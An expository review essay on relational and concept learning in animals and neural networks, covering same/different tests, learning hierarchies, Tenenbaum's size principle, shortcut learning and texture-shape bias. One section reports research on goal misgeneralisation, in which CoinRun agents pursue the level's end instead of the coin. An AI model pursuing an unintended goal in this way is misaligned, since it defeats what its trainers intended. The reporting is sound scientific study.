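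1. An animal can pass matching and same/different tests by responding to how much the items vary, without representing a relation between them.
2. When displays contain many items, so that the amount of variability and the relation can come apart, pigeons and baboons follow the variability.
3. With pairs the two cannot come apart, so in relational matching an animal can choose the pair that varies as much as the sample.
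4. The successes of symbol-trained chimpanzees are open to the same explanation, or to the explanation that the symbols turned the task into ordinary matching.
5. No other evidence requires us to credit animals with more, so we should not.

The claim about large displays is the best supported, but the test shows only which strategy a learner used. Young and Wasserman gave college students the 16-icon task without using the words "same" and "different". Zentall and colleagues report that about 20% of the students gave graded answers, much as pigeons and baboons do. Those students certainly had the concept of sameness, so a learner may use variability while being capable of something else.

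Zentall and colleagues also suggest that all learners may judge variability and differ only in how much of it they accept as "same". A learner who answers "same" only when there is no variability will seem to be using an all-or-none relation, while one whose cutoff is halfway along the scale will respond as the pigeons do. If so, the species differ in degree on this task, and the students' apparently categorical answers would be as weak a sign of a relation as the pigeons' graded ones.

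The claim about pairs is harder to answer. The baboons and crows that later succeeded with pairs refute the idea that only symbol-trained apes can do so, but they could have matched by variability, because pairs that match in relation always match in variability too. However, the variability account seems to make the task too easy. Flemming's macaques could tell identical pairs from different ones, and macaques can match pictures by colour, shape and size. If the variability of a pair were just another visible quality, they should have been able to match by it as well, yet they stayed at about 55% correct. Defenders of Penn and his co-authors can say that the monkeys noticed variability only when the background signalled which pair to pick. But they would then need to explain what the successful baboons and crows had that these monkeys lacked.

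A decisive test needs relations that an animal can't judge from how much the objects vary, so more trials with identical and different pairs are unlikely to settle this. Sarah passed such a test in 1981, when she judged that a can opener goes with a can as a key goes with a padlock. Both pairs consist of different objects, so she couldn't have used variability to match them. But she was one animal with extraordinary training, and she may have separately associated each tool with opening. Rattermann and Gentner's task, which pits an object's position in a series against its appearance, would be a good test for crows and baboons, because it requires no language and an animal can't find the right object by adding up the differences within the series.

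Penn and his co-authors are right that most demonstrations of "same" and "different" in animals so far don't require a relation with roles. Their conclusion that animals lack such relations is less well supported. Herman and two colleagues made this point in a reply about their dolphins, whose responses depended on which object filled which role. It is not obvious how variability would explain those responses.

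### More than a general rule, or something different

We can compare each criterion with the general rule by looking for animals that have one without the other. Relational matching with pairs clearly requires more than the matching rule, because the infant chimpanzees matched new objects at once but could not match pairs. An animal that could not tell identical things from different ones could not match the pairs. The requirement is weaker with 16-icon displays, because an animal can match them by the amount of variety alone.

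Free recombination also requires more than a rule that transfers, at least where the same parts exchange roles. A bird can peck the matching picture for any sample without being able to use sameness in any other combination. This criterion is the closest to the everyday idea of having a concept, and it has the least evidence from animals.

Herrnstein's criterion requires something different. Vaughan's slides had no relation for the birds to discover, so the birds had to learn individually which set each slide belonged to. A bird could do this and still fail to match a single new picture. Herrnstein accepted this, since he ranked abstract relations above concepts and thought that animals learn such relations only with difficulty.

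Of the three properties that define equivalence, only reflexivity involves a general rule. An animal shows reflexivity by matching any new item to itself, which is the ordinary matching rule. Symmetry and transitivity involve links between particular things, such as a circle and a colour, so testing for them doesn't show whether the animal can recognise sameness in a new setting.

Herrnstein's criterion is different, but it could still help to decide whether a pigeon has the concept of sameness. An experimenter could take birds that answer "same" and "different" correctly for new pictures and teach them a new response, such as pecking a green key, to a few identical pairs. If the birds then pecked the green key for identical pairs that looked nothing like those few, but not for pairs of different pictures, they would be using the relation outside the task in which they learned it.

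## Whether the levels form a ladder, a set of strategies or a continuum

Psychologists have often ranked kinds of learning from simple to advanced. Robert Gagné, who studied human teaching and learning, described eight types in *The Conditions of Learning* (1970). Thomas (1980), in *Evolution of Intelligence*, adapted the list to animals because he wanted a scale of intelligence to compare with measures of brain evolution. He revised it slightly in *Investigating cognitive abilities in animals* (1996). Herrnstein's scale in *Levels of stimulus control* has five levels and covers only how animals sort what they see. The table roughly aligns the three scales by what the learner acquires.

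| What the learner acquires | Gagné | Thomas | Herrnstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weaker or stronger reaction to a repeated stimulus | | 1. Habituation, sensitisation | |
| An expectation that one event follows another | 1. Signal learning | 2. Signal learning | |
| One response to one stimulus | 2. Stimulus–response learning | 3. Stimulus–response learning | 1. Discrimination |
| A series of responses | 3. Chaining; 4. Verbal associations | 4. Chaining | |
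| Many separate responses, each to its own stimulus | 5. Discrimination learning | 5. Concurrent discriminations | 2. Rote categorisation |
| A class that extends to new members | 6. Concept learning | 6. Absolute class concepts | 3. Open-ended categorisation |
| A class through which new learning spreads | | | 4. Concepts |
| A relation that holds for any items | 6. Concept learning | 6. Relative class concepts | 5. Abstract relations |
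| A statement or logical condition that links classes | 7. Rule learning | 7. "And", "or" and "if–then" concepts; 8. "If and only if" concepts | |
| A combination of rules that solves a new problem | 8. Problem solving | | |

Gagné put concepts below rules, which seems to reverse the order of cue, rule and concept, but he used the words differently. EdTech Books' *Robert Gagné and the Systematic Design of Instruction* explains that a rule in his sense relates two or more concepts, such as what to do if a tyre is flat. Following that rule requires knowing what counts as a tyre and what counts as flat. The pigeon's rule "if the sample is a duck, choose the duck" ties one picture to one response, so on his scale it belongs with discrimination learning, a step below concepts. He counted oddity (picking the odd one out) as a concept, so "choose the match" would presumably be one too.

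"If–then" is ambiguous in the same way. Thomas put if–then concepts at level 7, but he rejected most animal experiments on conditional learning as evidence for them, because the animals could have memorised which items brought food. He and Burdyn trained squirrel monkeys to choose a pair of identical objects after seeing a triangle and a pair of different objects after seeing a heptagon. They used 120 triangles and 120 heptagons, with new pairs of objects on every trial, so memorising would not work. A monkey that follows this rule links whole classes, which Thomas places two levels above rote learning. Rote learning would be enough for the pigeon's rule about ducks.

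The scales disagree about relations. Thomas put classes such as trees on the same level as relations such as oddity, while Herrnstein put two steps between them. Thomas's own evidence favoured separating them, as Herrnstein did. In 1996 he accepted that several birds and mammals could learn classes, but he knew of no convincing case of relational learning outside the primates. Later experiments found it in pigeons and nutcrackers, though these birds needed many examples.

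### Lower levels as prerequisites

Thomas argued that lower levels are generally prerequisites for higher ones, so the highest level an animal reaches measures its general cognitive ability. He proposed ranking animals with the same highest level by how much they can do at that level. For level 5, for example, he cited Bernhard Rensch, who had taught animals to tell apart several pairs of patterns at once. Perch learned four pairs, trout six, rats eight, donkeys 13, and horses and elephants 20. But these numbers partly measure eyesight. Bailey, McDaniel and Thomas (2007), in *Approaches to the study of higher cognitive functions related to creativity*, suggest that rats might do as well as horses with smells, since rats tested with smells form learning sets as well as monkeys do.

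The argument for a ladder is partly logical at the top levels. "A if and only if B" means "if A then B, and if B then A", so it contains two if–then statements. There is also some evidence from people, as Bourne reported in 1970 that they learned "and" and "or" concepts fastest, then "if–then", then "if and only if".

But a learner doesn't have to build a rule the way a logician defines it. Suppose every shape is a triangle or a heptagon, and an animal gets food for choosing displays in which the left shape is a triangle if and only if the right one is. The correct displays are those with two triangles or two heptagons, so an animal that can judge whether two shapes are of the same kind can solve this apparent level 8 task at level 6, without learning either if–then statement.

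"Prerequisite" can refer to what a species can do or to the course of learning. Thomas mainly meant that an animal capable of a higher level is also capable of the lower ones. That is plausible, but he partly assumed it, since he took any animal that succeeded at level 5 to be capable of levels 1 to 4. An animal that failed at a lower level under suitable conditions but succeeded at a higher one would refute his claim.

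A stronger claim is that each learner climbs through the levels on each task, but some learners seem to skip a step. In Wright's 1997 experiment, some pigeons learned the general matching rule, but no group showed the pattern that if–then rules would produce. Pigeons that began same/different training with 1,024 pictures also learned the rule, although they had little chance to memorise pairs. These cases are not conclusive, because Wright tested his birds only after training, and they may have passed quickly through a lower level before then.

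*Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network* describes a model of the insect brain that learns sameness and difference from a drop in its cells' response to a stimulus that was just presented. This drop resembles habituation, the bottom level of Thomas's scale, yet it supports matching with new stimuli, which belongs at level 6. The drop fades quickly, so the model can match stimuli only when the delay between them is short. Honeybees have the same limitation, whereas capuchins' judgements of same and different don't depend on the delay. A bee and a capuchin may therefore pass the same transfer test by different means, although a ladder would put them on the same rung.

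Learning sets are also hard to place, because "win-stay, lose-shift" is a general rule that requires no concept of any class. In 1996 Thomas thought the rule might be either a kind of reasoning, which would belong at level 7, or two habits learned by rote, which would belong at level 5. Bailey and colleagues put it at level 5, after what they call years of indecision.

### Different strategies under different training

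Katz and colleagues criticise the habit of asking which species have an ability, and they mention both Herrnstein's and Thomas's scales in this criticism. They think interest in levels encouraged the habit, and that researchers often concluded that a species lacked an ability after one experiment with little variation in its conditions.

Katz and Wright (2020) propose asking how animals learn a relation, as in their own experiments with growing sets of pictures. They report data from six species, all of which eventually reached full transfer in the same/different task. Species that all reach full transfer differ only in degree, but a species that stays at chance however the experimenter changes the training may lack the ability.

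On this view, memorising displays, learning if–then rules and learning a general rule are different solutions to the same problem, and an animal's training determines which one it uses. The pigeon experiments fit this view well, because the birds' solution has varied with the number of pictures, the number of pecks at the sample and perhaps the position of the screen.

The criticism is a little unfair to Thomas, who also told researchers to adapt tests to the animal's senses and not to take failure at face value. But if we can always blame a failure on the procedure, no result could ever show that an animal lacks an ability. Katz and colleagues advise suspending judgement until we know which variables matter for each species. Eventually, though, failure under every condition that helped other species should count as evidence that the animal lacks the ability.

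### Two systems for learning categories

If animals have several strategies, these may depend on separate parts of the brain. Soto and Wasserman describe the proposal that people have two systems for learning categories. The implicit system learns associations slowly, from errors, and depends on the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. The explicit system uses working memory and attention to test hypotheses, and depends on the prefrontal cortex.

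*Categorization*, a review of work with animals, describes two tasks that provide much of the evidence. Each item has two features, such as the width and tilt of a set of stripes, which we can each score from 0 to 100. In the rule-based task, items with a width below 50 belong to category A and the rest to category B, whatever their tilt. In the information-integration task, the boundary between the categories runs diagonally. An item might belong to A if its tilt score is higher than its width score, so the learner has to use both features. Apart from this 45-degree rotation, the two tasks are essentially identical, with categories equally far apart and equally compact.

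People, macaques and capuchins learn the rule-based task faster than the other one, whereas pigeons learn both at the same speed. Rats have shown no sign of separate systems either. Some researchers conclude that only primates have the explicit system.

*One Giant Leap for Categorizers* adds that people's accuracy in a rule-based task often jumps suddenly, as if they had discovered the rule. The researchers divided the trials into blocks of six and lined up the participants' scores at the point where each reached 83% correct. This method can create a jump by chance, since someone who guesses gets at least five out of six right in 11% of blocks. But these participants stayed at the higher level for many blocks, whereas a lucky guesser would soon fall back.

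A single learning system could also produce these results. A learner that can attend to width and ignore tilt will find the rule-based task easier, so pigeons may just be worse at ignoring a feature. The line between primates and other animals is also doubtful. *Mechanisms underlying speech sound discrimination and categorization in humans and zebra finches* reports some evidence of more analytical learning in zebra finches, though with sounds rather than pictures.

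Even if there are two systems, they don't correspond to lower and upper levels of generalisation. The "rule" in the rule-based task concerns one feature, so a learner can solve the task with a single cue and a cutoff. Pigeons show no sign of the explicit system in these experiments, yet they can learn the general same/different rule. Either that rule doesn't need the explicit system, or pigeons have the system and comparing these two tasks fails to detect it.

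### From graded to rule-like generalisation

Tenenbaum argues in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* that rules and similarity are two ends of a continuum. He asked eight people to imagine a computer program that accepts only some of the numbers up to 100. They saw one or four accepted numbers and rated how likely the program was to accept each of 30 others.

After seeing only 16, people gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, though they rated 8 slightly above 9, and 17 slightly above 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they were almost certain that the program accepted exactly the powers of two. After seeing 16, 23, 19 and 20, they thought nearby numbers were likely to be accepted, and their ratings fell below 50% about two or three numbers beyond the highest or lowest example.

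Tenenbaum explains all three results with one calculation. The learner considers many hypotheses, each of which is a set of numbers the program might accept. If the examples come at random from the true set, the probability of seeing them is

*P*(examples | *h*) = 1 / |*h*|ⁿ

Here *h* is a hypothesis that contains all the examples, |*h*| is its number of members, and *n* is the number of examples. A hypothesis that leaves out any example gets a probability of zero. Smaller sets do better than larger ones, and their advantage multiplies with every example. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle.

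There are six powers of two up to 100 (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64) and 50 even numbers. After the learner sees 16, "powers of two" has a likelihood of 1/6 and "even numbers" 1/50, a ratio of about 8 to 1. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, the ratio is (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1. If the program accepted all even numbers, four random examples would be very unlikely to all be powers of two.

The learner judges a new number by adding up the probabilities of all the hypotheses that contain it. This extends Shepard's calculation for berries, which covered a single example. Suppose there are only three hypotheses, all equally likely at the start: powers of two, even numbers, and the 11 numbers from 10 to 20. The table shows the chance that the program accepts each of several new numbers.

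| New number | After seeing 16 | After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 67% | Almost 100% |
| 18 | 40% | 0.02% |
| 17 | 33% | 0% |
| 28 | 7% | 0.02% |

The first column of percentages is graded because all three hypotheses are still plausible. In the second, one hypothesis has nearly all the probability, so the learner seems to follow a rule, although its method hasn't changed. With 16, 23, 19 and 20, many ranges of similar size remain possible (16 to 23, 15 to 24 and so on), so generalisation stays graded even after four examples.

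Tenenbaum's full model has 5,083 hypotheses and accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings. A version that ignored the size of the sets accounted for 74%, and one that used only the smallest set accounted for 47%. The ratings came from only eight people, but the full model also did best in a word-learning experiment, in which people saw, for example, one or three Dalmatians with a made-up name and had to pick out other things with that name.

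The model explains how a learner chooses among hypotheses but not where they come from. Someone who has never heard of powers of two can't settle on that hypothesis, however many examples they see. Likewise, a pigeon that can't represent sameness won't learn the matching rule by updating probabilities. The continuum may therefore cover only part of what the levels describe.

Memorising is a further difficulty. The set "exactly 16, 8, 2 and 64" has only four members, so the size principle favours it over the powers of two by (6/4)⁴, or about 5 to 1, and repeating the same examples increases this ratio. People don't seem to consider such a list, and Tenenbaum leaves it out of the model. But pigeons memorise readily, so a model of pigeons would have to include lists and specify how likely the bird considers each one before seeing any examples. Such a model might explain why birds that kept training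 on the same eight pictures never transferred to new ones.

The size principle also depends on how the learner gets the examples. If someone else had chosen the four numbers without knowing the program, and the program had only accepted them, the fact that they were all powers of two would reveal nothing about the program. "Powers of two" and "even numbers" would then fit equally well. Most animal experiments also differ from the number game in having at least two categories or responses. *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions* (Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues, 2019) reports that leading models of categorisation make qualitatively different predictions from the account of generalisation that Tenenbaum published with Thomas Griffiths in 2001. So we can't assume that a model of the number game will also work for pigeons sorting pictures.

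### Results that would separate the views

The three views are partly compatible. Tenenbaum himself suggests that separate brain circuits might approximate his calculation, some using similarity and others using rules. The views conflict only when we take them as claims about how one learner comes to solve one task.

Testing pigeons with new pictures during training, as Wright proposed, would help distinguish the three views, especially if the tests also included withheld arrangements. The ladder view predicts that every bird will first memorise displays, then handle withheld arrangements, and only then handle new pictures. The strategy view predicts that the sequence will depend on the training, and that some birds will go straight to the general rule. On the continuum view, birds that start with the same expectations and see the same examples equally often should generalise alike. Extra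 pecks at the sample should therefore make no difference, which fits the 2008 replication but not Wright's 1997 results.

Sudden improvement would not show whether the levels form a ladder, a set of strategies or a continuum, because a single mechanism can also produce a sharp change. In the number game, three more examples raise the odds from 8:1 to 4,800:1.

A reversal, where the same variable helps in one situation and hurts in another, is harder to explain with a single mechanism. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found one in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*. Forty people learned the order of seven items by choosing the higher-ranking of two and being told whether they were right. In one test they compared familiar items, with no useful information on the screen. The other test used new items, and the screen showed how each ranked against its neighbours.

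When two items were further apart in the order, people were more accurate if the items were familiar, but less accurate and slower if they were new. This makes sense if people remember a familiar order as something like positions on a line, where distant items are easy to tell apart, but work through a new order step by step, with a chance of error at each step. Fifteen of 18 language models showed the same reversal in accuracy. The experiment is good evidence that one person can use both strategies, but it doesn't show that familiarity alone determines which one they use, because the tests with familiar and new items also differed in what was on the screen.

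A similar experiment could test whether one pigeon uses two strategies. On Wright's floor screen, an experimenter could train the bird with three cartoons on a red background, where it must peck the sample once, and three others on a green background, where it must peck 20 times. If the bird then matched new cartoons on green but guessed on red, it would have learned the general rule but still be using memorised displays on red. The examples it had seen would not explain the difference.

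## Shortcuts in neural networks

A network can get the right answers by learning a different rule from the one its trainers intended. Geirhos and colleagues sort the rules a network might learn into four groups, according to which tests each rule passes. In their example, a small network has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The stars are also bigger, so they contain more white pixels.

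| Rule | Group | Training pictures | New pictures of the same kind | Shapes in other places | Shapes in other sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Star" if any pixel is white | Fails even in training | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| A memorised answer for each picture | Fits only the training data | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Location | Shortcut | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Number of white pixels | Shortcut | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
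| Shape | Intended solution | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The network had learned to rely on location, so it did well on new pictures of the same kind but performed at chance when location no longer predicted the answer. Even if it had passed the second test, the researchers could not have concluded that it recognised shapes, because a network that counts white pixels would also have passed.

Location was easy to learn because this network was fully connected, so every pixel had its own weights. Such a network can add up the brightness in the two star corners, subtract the brightness in the two moon corners, and answer "star" if the result is positive. Recognising a shape wherever it appears is much harder. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors across the picture, could not have taken this shortcut.

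Shortcuts also occur in practical applications. One network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token in the image, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others.

### Why networks pick up one feature rather than another

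Location, size and shape all give the right answer for every training picture, so the labels alone don't determine which one the network learns. That also depends on other factors, such as the network's architecture, the error measure and the algorithm that updates the weights. Researchers call the resulting tendency to learn one feature over another the network's inductive bias.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made pictures of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours. When colour and shape predicted the label equally well, two standard kinds of network mostly learned colour. When shape and texture were equally predictive, they mostly learned shape. The order was the same before training, when a simple classifier fitted to the networks' internal activity could identify colour best, then shape, then texture. In some layers, training made shape harder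 to identify, although shape predicted the label perfectly.

Networks may also rely on an easy feature that is less reliable than a hard one. In another of Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, the network could extract the easy feature by adding up digits, while the hard one depended on a combination of digits. When the easy feature matched the label in 80% of cases and the hard one in 90%, the network still relied mainly on the easy one. But there were only 256 training examples, so the hard feature would be right only about 26 more times than the easy one, and more data might have changed the outcome.

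In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained four kinds of network on 50,000 pictures, each of which joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. The networks learned to use only the digit. Shuffling the photographs among the pictures made no difference to their answers, whereas shuffling the digits lowered their accuracy to chance. When the researchers trained one of these networks on the photographs alone, it got 95.4% right, so it was able to learn to tell the cars from the trucks.

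Relying on the digit is reasonable here, since it is the better predictor. The more surprising result came from artificial data, in which each example was a list of 50 numbers. One number could separate the classes with a single cutoff, but only with 95% accuracy. Each of the others predicted the class perfectly but needed six cutoffs, because the classes alternated in seven bands. Networks trained on these lists used only the single-cutoff number and got about 95% of new examples right, although the same networks reached 100% when the researchers removed that number. They had scored between 98% and almost 100% in training, so they must have fitted the additional training examples in a way that did not carry over to new ones, as memorising would.

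Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, meaning how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, meaning how easily the network can extract it. They analysed a simplified network with one hidden layer and found that it depends more on whichever feature has the larger value of

*a* × μ

Here *a* is the feature's availability, and μ is the distance from each class's average to the dividing line, in standard deviations. A feature with 90% predictivity has a μ of 1.28, and one with 80% has a μ of 0.84. The less predictive feature therefore dominates if it is more than about 1.5 times as available (1.28 / 0.84). In a network whose units only add up their inputs, availability made no difference.

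A feature's size in the picture affects its availability. Hermann and colleagues trained a network on pictures of a circle and a square, whose colours each gave an imperfect hint about the label. The best rule uses both hints. When the circle was much larger than the square, the network relied on the circle's colour more than the best rule would, even if that colour was the less reliable hint. This may be why networks often learn the background instead of the object, since the background usually fills more of the picture. Networks trained to tell water birds from land birds did better on birds in the wrong surroundings when the experimenters shrank the background or removed its colour.

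However, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its predictivity (its correlation with the true label).

The Rescorla–Wagner rule gives a simple model of this competition. Suppose that two cues always appear together, both predict food perfectly, and the animal learns about one ten times as fast as the other. Each error changes their values in a ratio of ten to one, so learning stops at about 0.91 and 0.09, when the two cues together fully predict the food. Geirhos and colleagues compare shortcut learning to blocking for a similar reason. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) describes networks that first learn from a few coarse patterns of light and dark. This reduces the corrections that would have taught them to use fine detail, which predicts the answer better.

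But under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, when some trials separate two cues, learning eventually favours the more reliable one, as it did with branches and green. Shah and colleagues' networks were trained on such examples and still learned the less reliable feature, so competition for a shared error can't be the whole explanation.

### What changes the preference

Switching to another common architecture may not do much to prevent shortcuts. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) trained three quite different kinds of network on data in which several cues predicted the label equally well. All three relied on the cues in a similar order, and colour was a strong cue. On photographs of faces, they tended to use ethnicity before gender or age.

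The amount of data matters more, but not always in the direction one would hope. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The description has two parts, the rule itself and the corrections needed where the rule predicts badly:

total cost = bits to describe the rule + *N* × extra bits per example

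Suppose there are *N* training examples and three possible rules. A background shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.5 bits per example for corrections. A rule about the animal itself takes 1,000 bits to describe and needs 0.05 bits per example for corrections. The third rule, which also uses obscure marks that show where each picture came from, takes 10,000 bits to describe but needs no corrections.

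| Training examples | Background shortcut | Rule about the animal | Rule that also uses obscure marks | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 | 1,005 | 10,000 | Shortcut |
| 10,000 | 5,100 | 1,500 | 10,000 | Animal |
| 1,000,000 | 500,100 | 51,000 | 10,000 | Obscure marks |

With these numbers, the rule about the animal works best in training only between 2,000 and 180,000 examples. Beyond that, the learner does better by using the marks, and may then fail on pictures from a new place. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks, and report that networks moved through the solutions in the predicted order. The experiment was deliberately artificial, so we cannot infer from it where the limits lie for ordinary photographs, but it is a reason to doubt that more data of the same kind will always remove shortcuts.

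Other recent work tries to change the preference for simple features directly. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the pictures that join digits to photographs, and reports that networks do use the photographs under a method that selects features from the largest components of the network's weights. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) adjusted the strength of the preference and found that the best strength depends on the task, so weakening it does not always help.

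### Texture and shape

The best-known test of feature preference sets texture against shape. One picture shows a cat with an elephant's skin. People see a cat, but the standard networks of the late 2010s classified it as an elephant. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), ResNet-50, a widely used network of that period, classifies by texture in 70% to 80% of such conflicts. Hermann and Lampinen's networks favoured shape over texture, so the preference depends on the training pictures.

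Researchers usually report a shape bias,

*n*ₛ / (*n*ₛ + *n*ₜ)

where *n*ₛ is the number of pictures the network classifies by shape and *n*ₜ the number it classifies by texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20%. They also object to the standard set of 1,280 conflict pictures, in which one cue often hides the other. When they asked people to name the textures, agreement was only 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With new pictures that show a single clear cue, it was 0.80.

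These problems have a large effect on the scores. Kim and colleagues tested a range of convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When the networks could give any label, they recognised 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures in the conflict pictures, a shape bias of 16%. When the researchers counted only answers from a short list, the figures were 20% and 30%, a shape bias of 40%. On the new pictures, the same networks recognised 46% of shapes and 63% of textures. These last two figures come from different kinds of object, so they do not fairly compare the two cues, but the networks evidently can use shape.

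Another problem, reported in *Visual Anagrams*, is that removing the background texture from the test pictures raised ordinary networks' shape-bias scores by about as much as training on pictures with altered textures had.

Recent networks still tend to favour texture unless their training counteracts it. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard networks relied mainly on texture when classifying pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, and that training guided by language moved them markedly towards shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports a similar change from training modelled on how human vision develops. However, the 2025 paper uses the usual shape-bias formula, so a higher score could mean that a network became better at recognising shapes or worse at recognising textures.

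### The agent that ran past the coin

Conflicts between cues can also show what a trained agent is pursuing. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game, as a test for agents that learn by trial and error. The character starts at the far left of each level and has to avoid obstacles to reach the only reward, a coin at the far right.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on this game and then moved the coin. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, going right and going to the coin had always brought the same reward, just as location and shape had always led to the same answer for the stars and moons.

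This can be hard to see from the raw scores. In a repetition of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) found that the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way to the end. If the baseline shows how often an agent picks up the coin by accident, the trained agent got it in only about 8% of the levels where it would otherwise have missed it. The agent had trained on 100,000 levels that differed in other ways, but the coin was at the right-hand end in all of them.

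A little variety of the right kind in training helped a great deal. Langosco and colleagues' agents did much better when the coin was in a random place in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with the coin placed at random within the last fifth of the level went to coins anywhere. But the amount of variety needed seems to vary. In a maze game where the reward was cheese in the top right corner, agents kept using location until the cheese could appear in quite a large area around the corner.

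It is harder to determine what the CoinRun agent had learned instead, because "go right" and "go to the end wall" fit the training equally well. To distinguish between them, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall. It kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the coin had no detectable effect on them. Training had therefore produced two different shortcuts in the same agent.

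Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills under new conditions but acts as if pursuing a different reward. It is less clear whether "go right" is a goal or only a habit. They propose distinguishing the two by calculating how well a goal and a fixed set of responses each explain the agent's movements, but they did this only in a small grid world.

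### How shortcuts relate to the levels

A shortcut can belong to any level on the scale of cue, rule and concept at which performance extends to new cases of the same kind, not just the lowest. The digit in Shah and colleagues' pictures is a shortcut at the level of a cue. The 100 conditional rules that let a network pass an in-distribution matching test are also a shortcut if the network's trainers wanted it to match any picture.

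A general rule can also be a shortcut. Suppose the correct picture in every training display of a matching task happens to be the brighter of the two options. A network could learn the single rule "choose the brighter picture". Because this rule is about a relation between the pictures, it applies to pictures the network has never seen. It would be as general as "choose the match", but it would fail whenever the matching picture was darker.

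A shortcut also doesn't have to be simple. In Marty and colleagues' theory, the rule that uses obscure marks is more complex than the intended one. Even in the star-and-moon pictures, whether location is simple depends on the learner. Neither "left" nor "top" predicts anything by itself, so a learner that described each picture by those two features would have to learn a combination of them. For a network with separate weights for each pixel, the location rule is just a sum.

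A level describes the range of cases a learned solution covers. Whether the solution is a shortcut depends on whether it gives the answers the trainer wants in those cases, which Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge is "in the eye of the beholder". If the designers of CoinRun had wanted a character that runs to the end of the game level, the same agent would have learned the intended solution, and one that turned back for a coin would have failed.

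Sometimes nobody has decided what the intended answer is. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had followed colour rather than shape. This is a mistake only if the trainer meant "lines". Every target in training was a yellow line, and a person given the same examples might have been unsure whether colour or shape mattered.

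### Unintended cues in animals and in networks

Geirhos and colleagues see shortcuts as the counterpart of the unintended cues that animals use. In their example, rats seemed to distinguish subtle colours in a maze, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and their apparent ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for odour. The story comes from a personal communication, so its details are hard to check. As with Clever Hans and the star-and-moon network, observers could not identify the cue from the right answers alone.

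The comparison with rats has limits. A rat can use anything it can smell, hear or see, including things the experimenter does not regard as part of the task, but a network that classifies pictures has only the pictures. Its shortcut must be in the data, where researchers can search for it, though the pattern may be too faint for people to see. Researchers can also train many networks from the same starting weights and change one thing at a time, which nobody can do with rats.

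Networks are also easier to test in one way, because researchers can keep the weights fixed and repeat a test as often as they like, whereas a pigeon may learn from the test. A network won't do badly out of fear, as an animal might, but strange test pictures can still mislead researchers. Altering one cue may change other features of the image, and a low score is then weak evidence of which cue the network normally uses.

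## Same and different in vision networks

For years, networks that could label photographs about as accurately as people had trouble telling whether two simple shapes were the same. The standard test comes from a set of 23 puzzles that François Fleuret and his colleagues published in 2011. Each picture shows a few closed black curves on a white background, and the learner has to work out the rule that separates two classes of pictures. In one puzzle, pictures in the first class contain two identical curves, and in another they contain three curves with the largest in the middle.

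In *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018) trained nine convolutional networks on every puzzle. The networks learned many of the puzzles about position but did worse on those about sameness. On one of the hardest, in which one shape is the mirror image of the other, the best network was still close to chance after a million examples, whereas people had learned the rule from about six.

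### Rules tied to an arrangement

The puzzles also differ in how their pictures look, so Ricci and colleagues made a fairer comparison. They placed two small square patterns of pixels on a blank image and used the same images for two tasks. In one, the network had to report whether the patterns were identical, and in the other, whether they were side by side or one above the other. The networks learned the position task at once. In the sameness task, more than half of them never did better than chance when the image was over 60 pixels wide, even with 20 million training images. The size of the patterns made no difference.

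If the networks were memorising patterns, larger patterns should have been much harder, because there are 512 possible patterns of 3 × 3 pixels but over 500 trillion of 7 × 7. Ricci and colleagues suggest that the networks instead learned "subtraction templates", detectors that subtract one region of the image from another at a fixed distance and direction. If the two regions are identical, the result is zero. Such a detector works for any pattern, but only for one relative placement of the two regions. Two 4 × 4 patterns have about 6,400 relative placements in an image 60 pixels wide, and about 62,000 in one 180 pixels wide.

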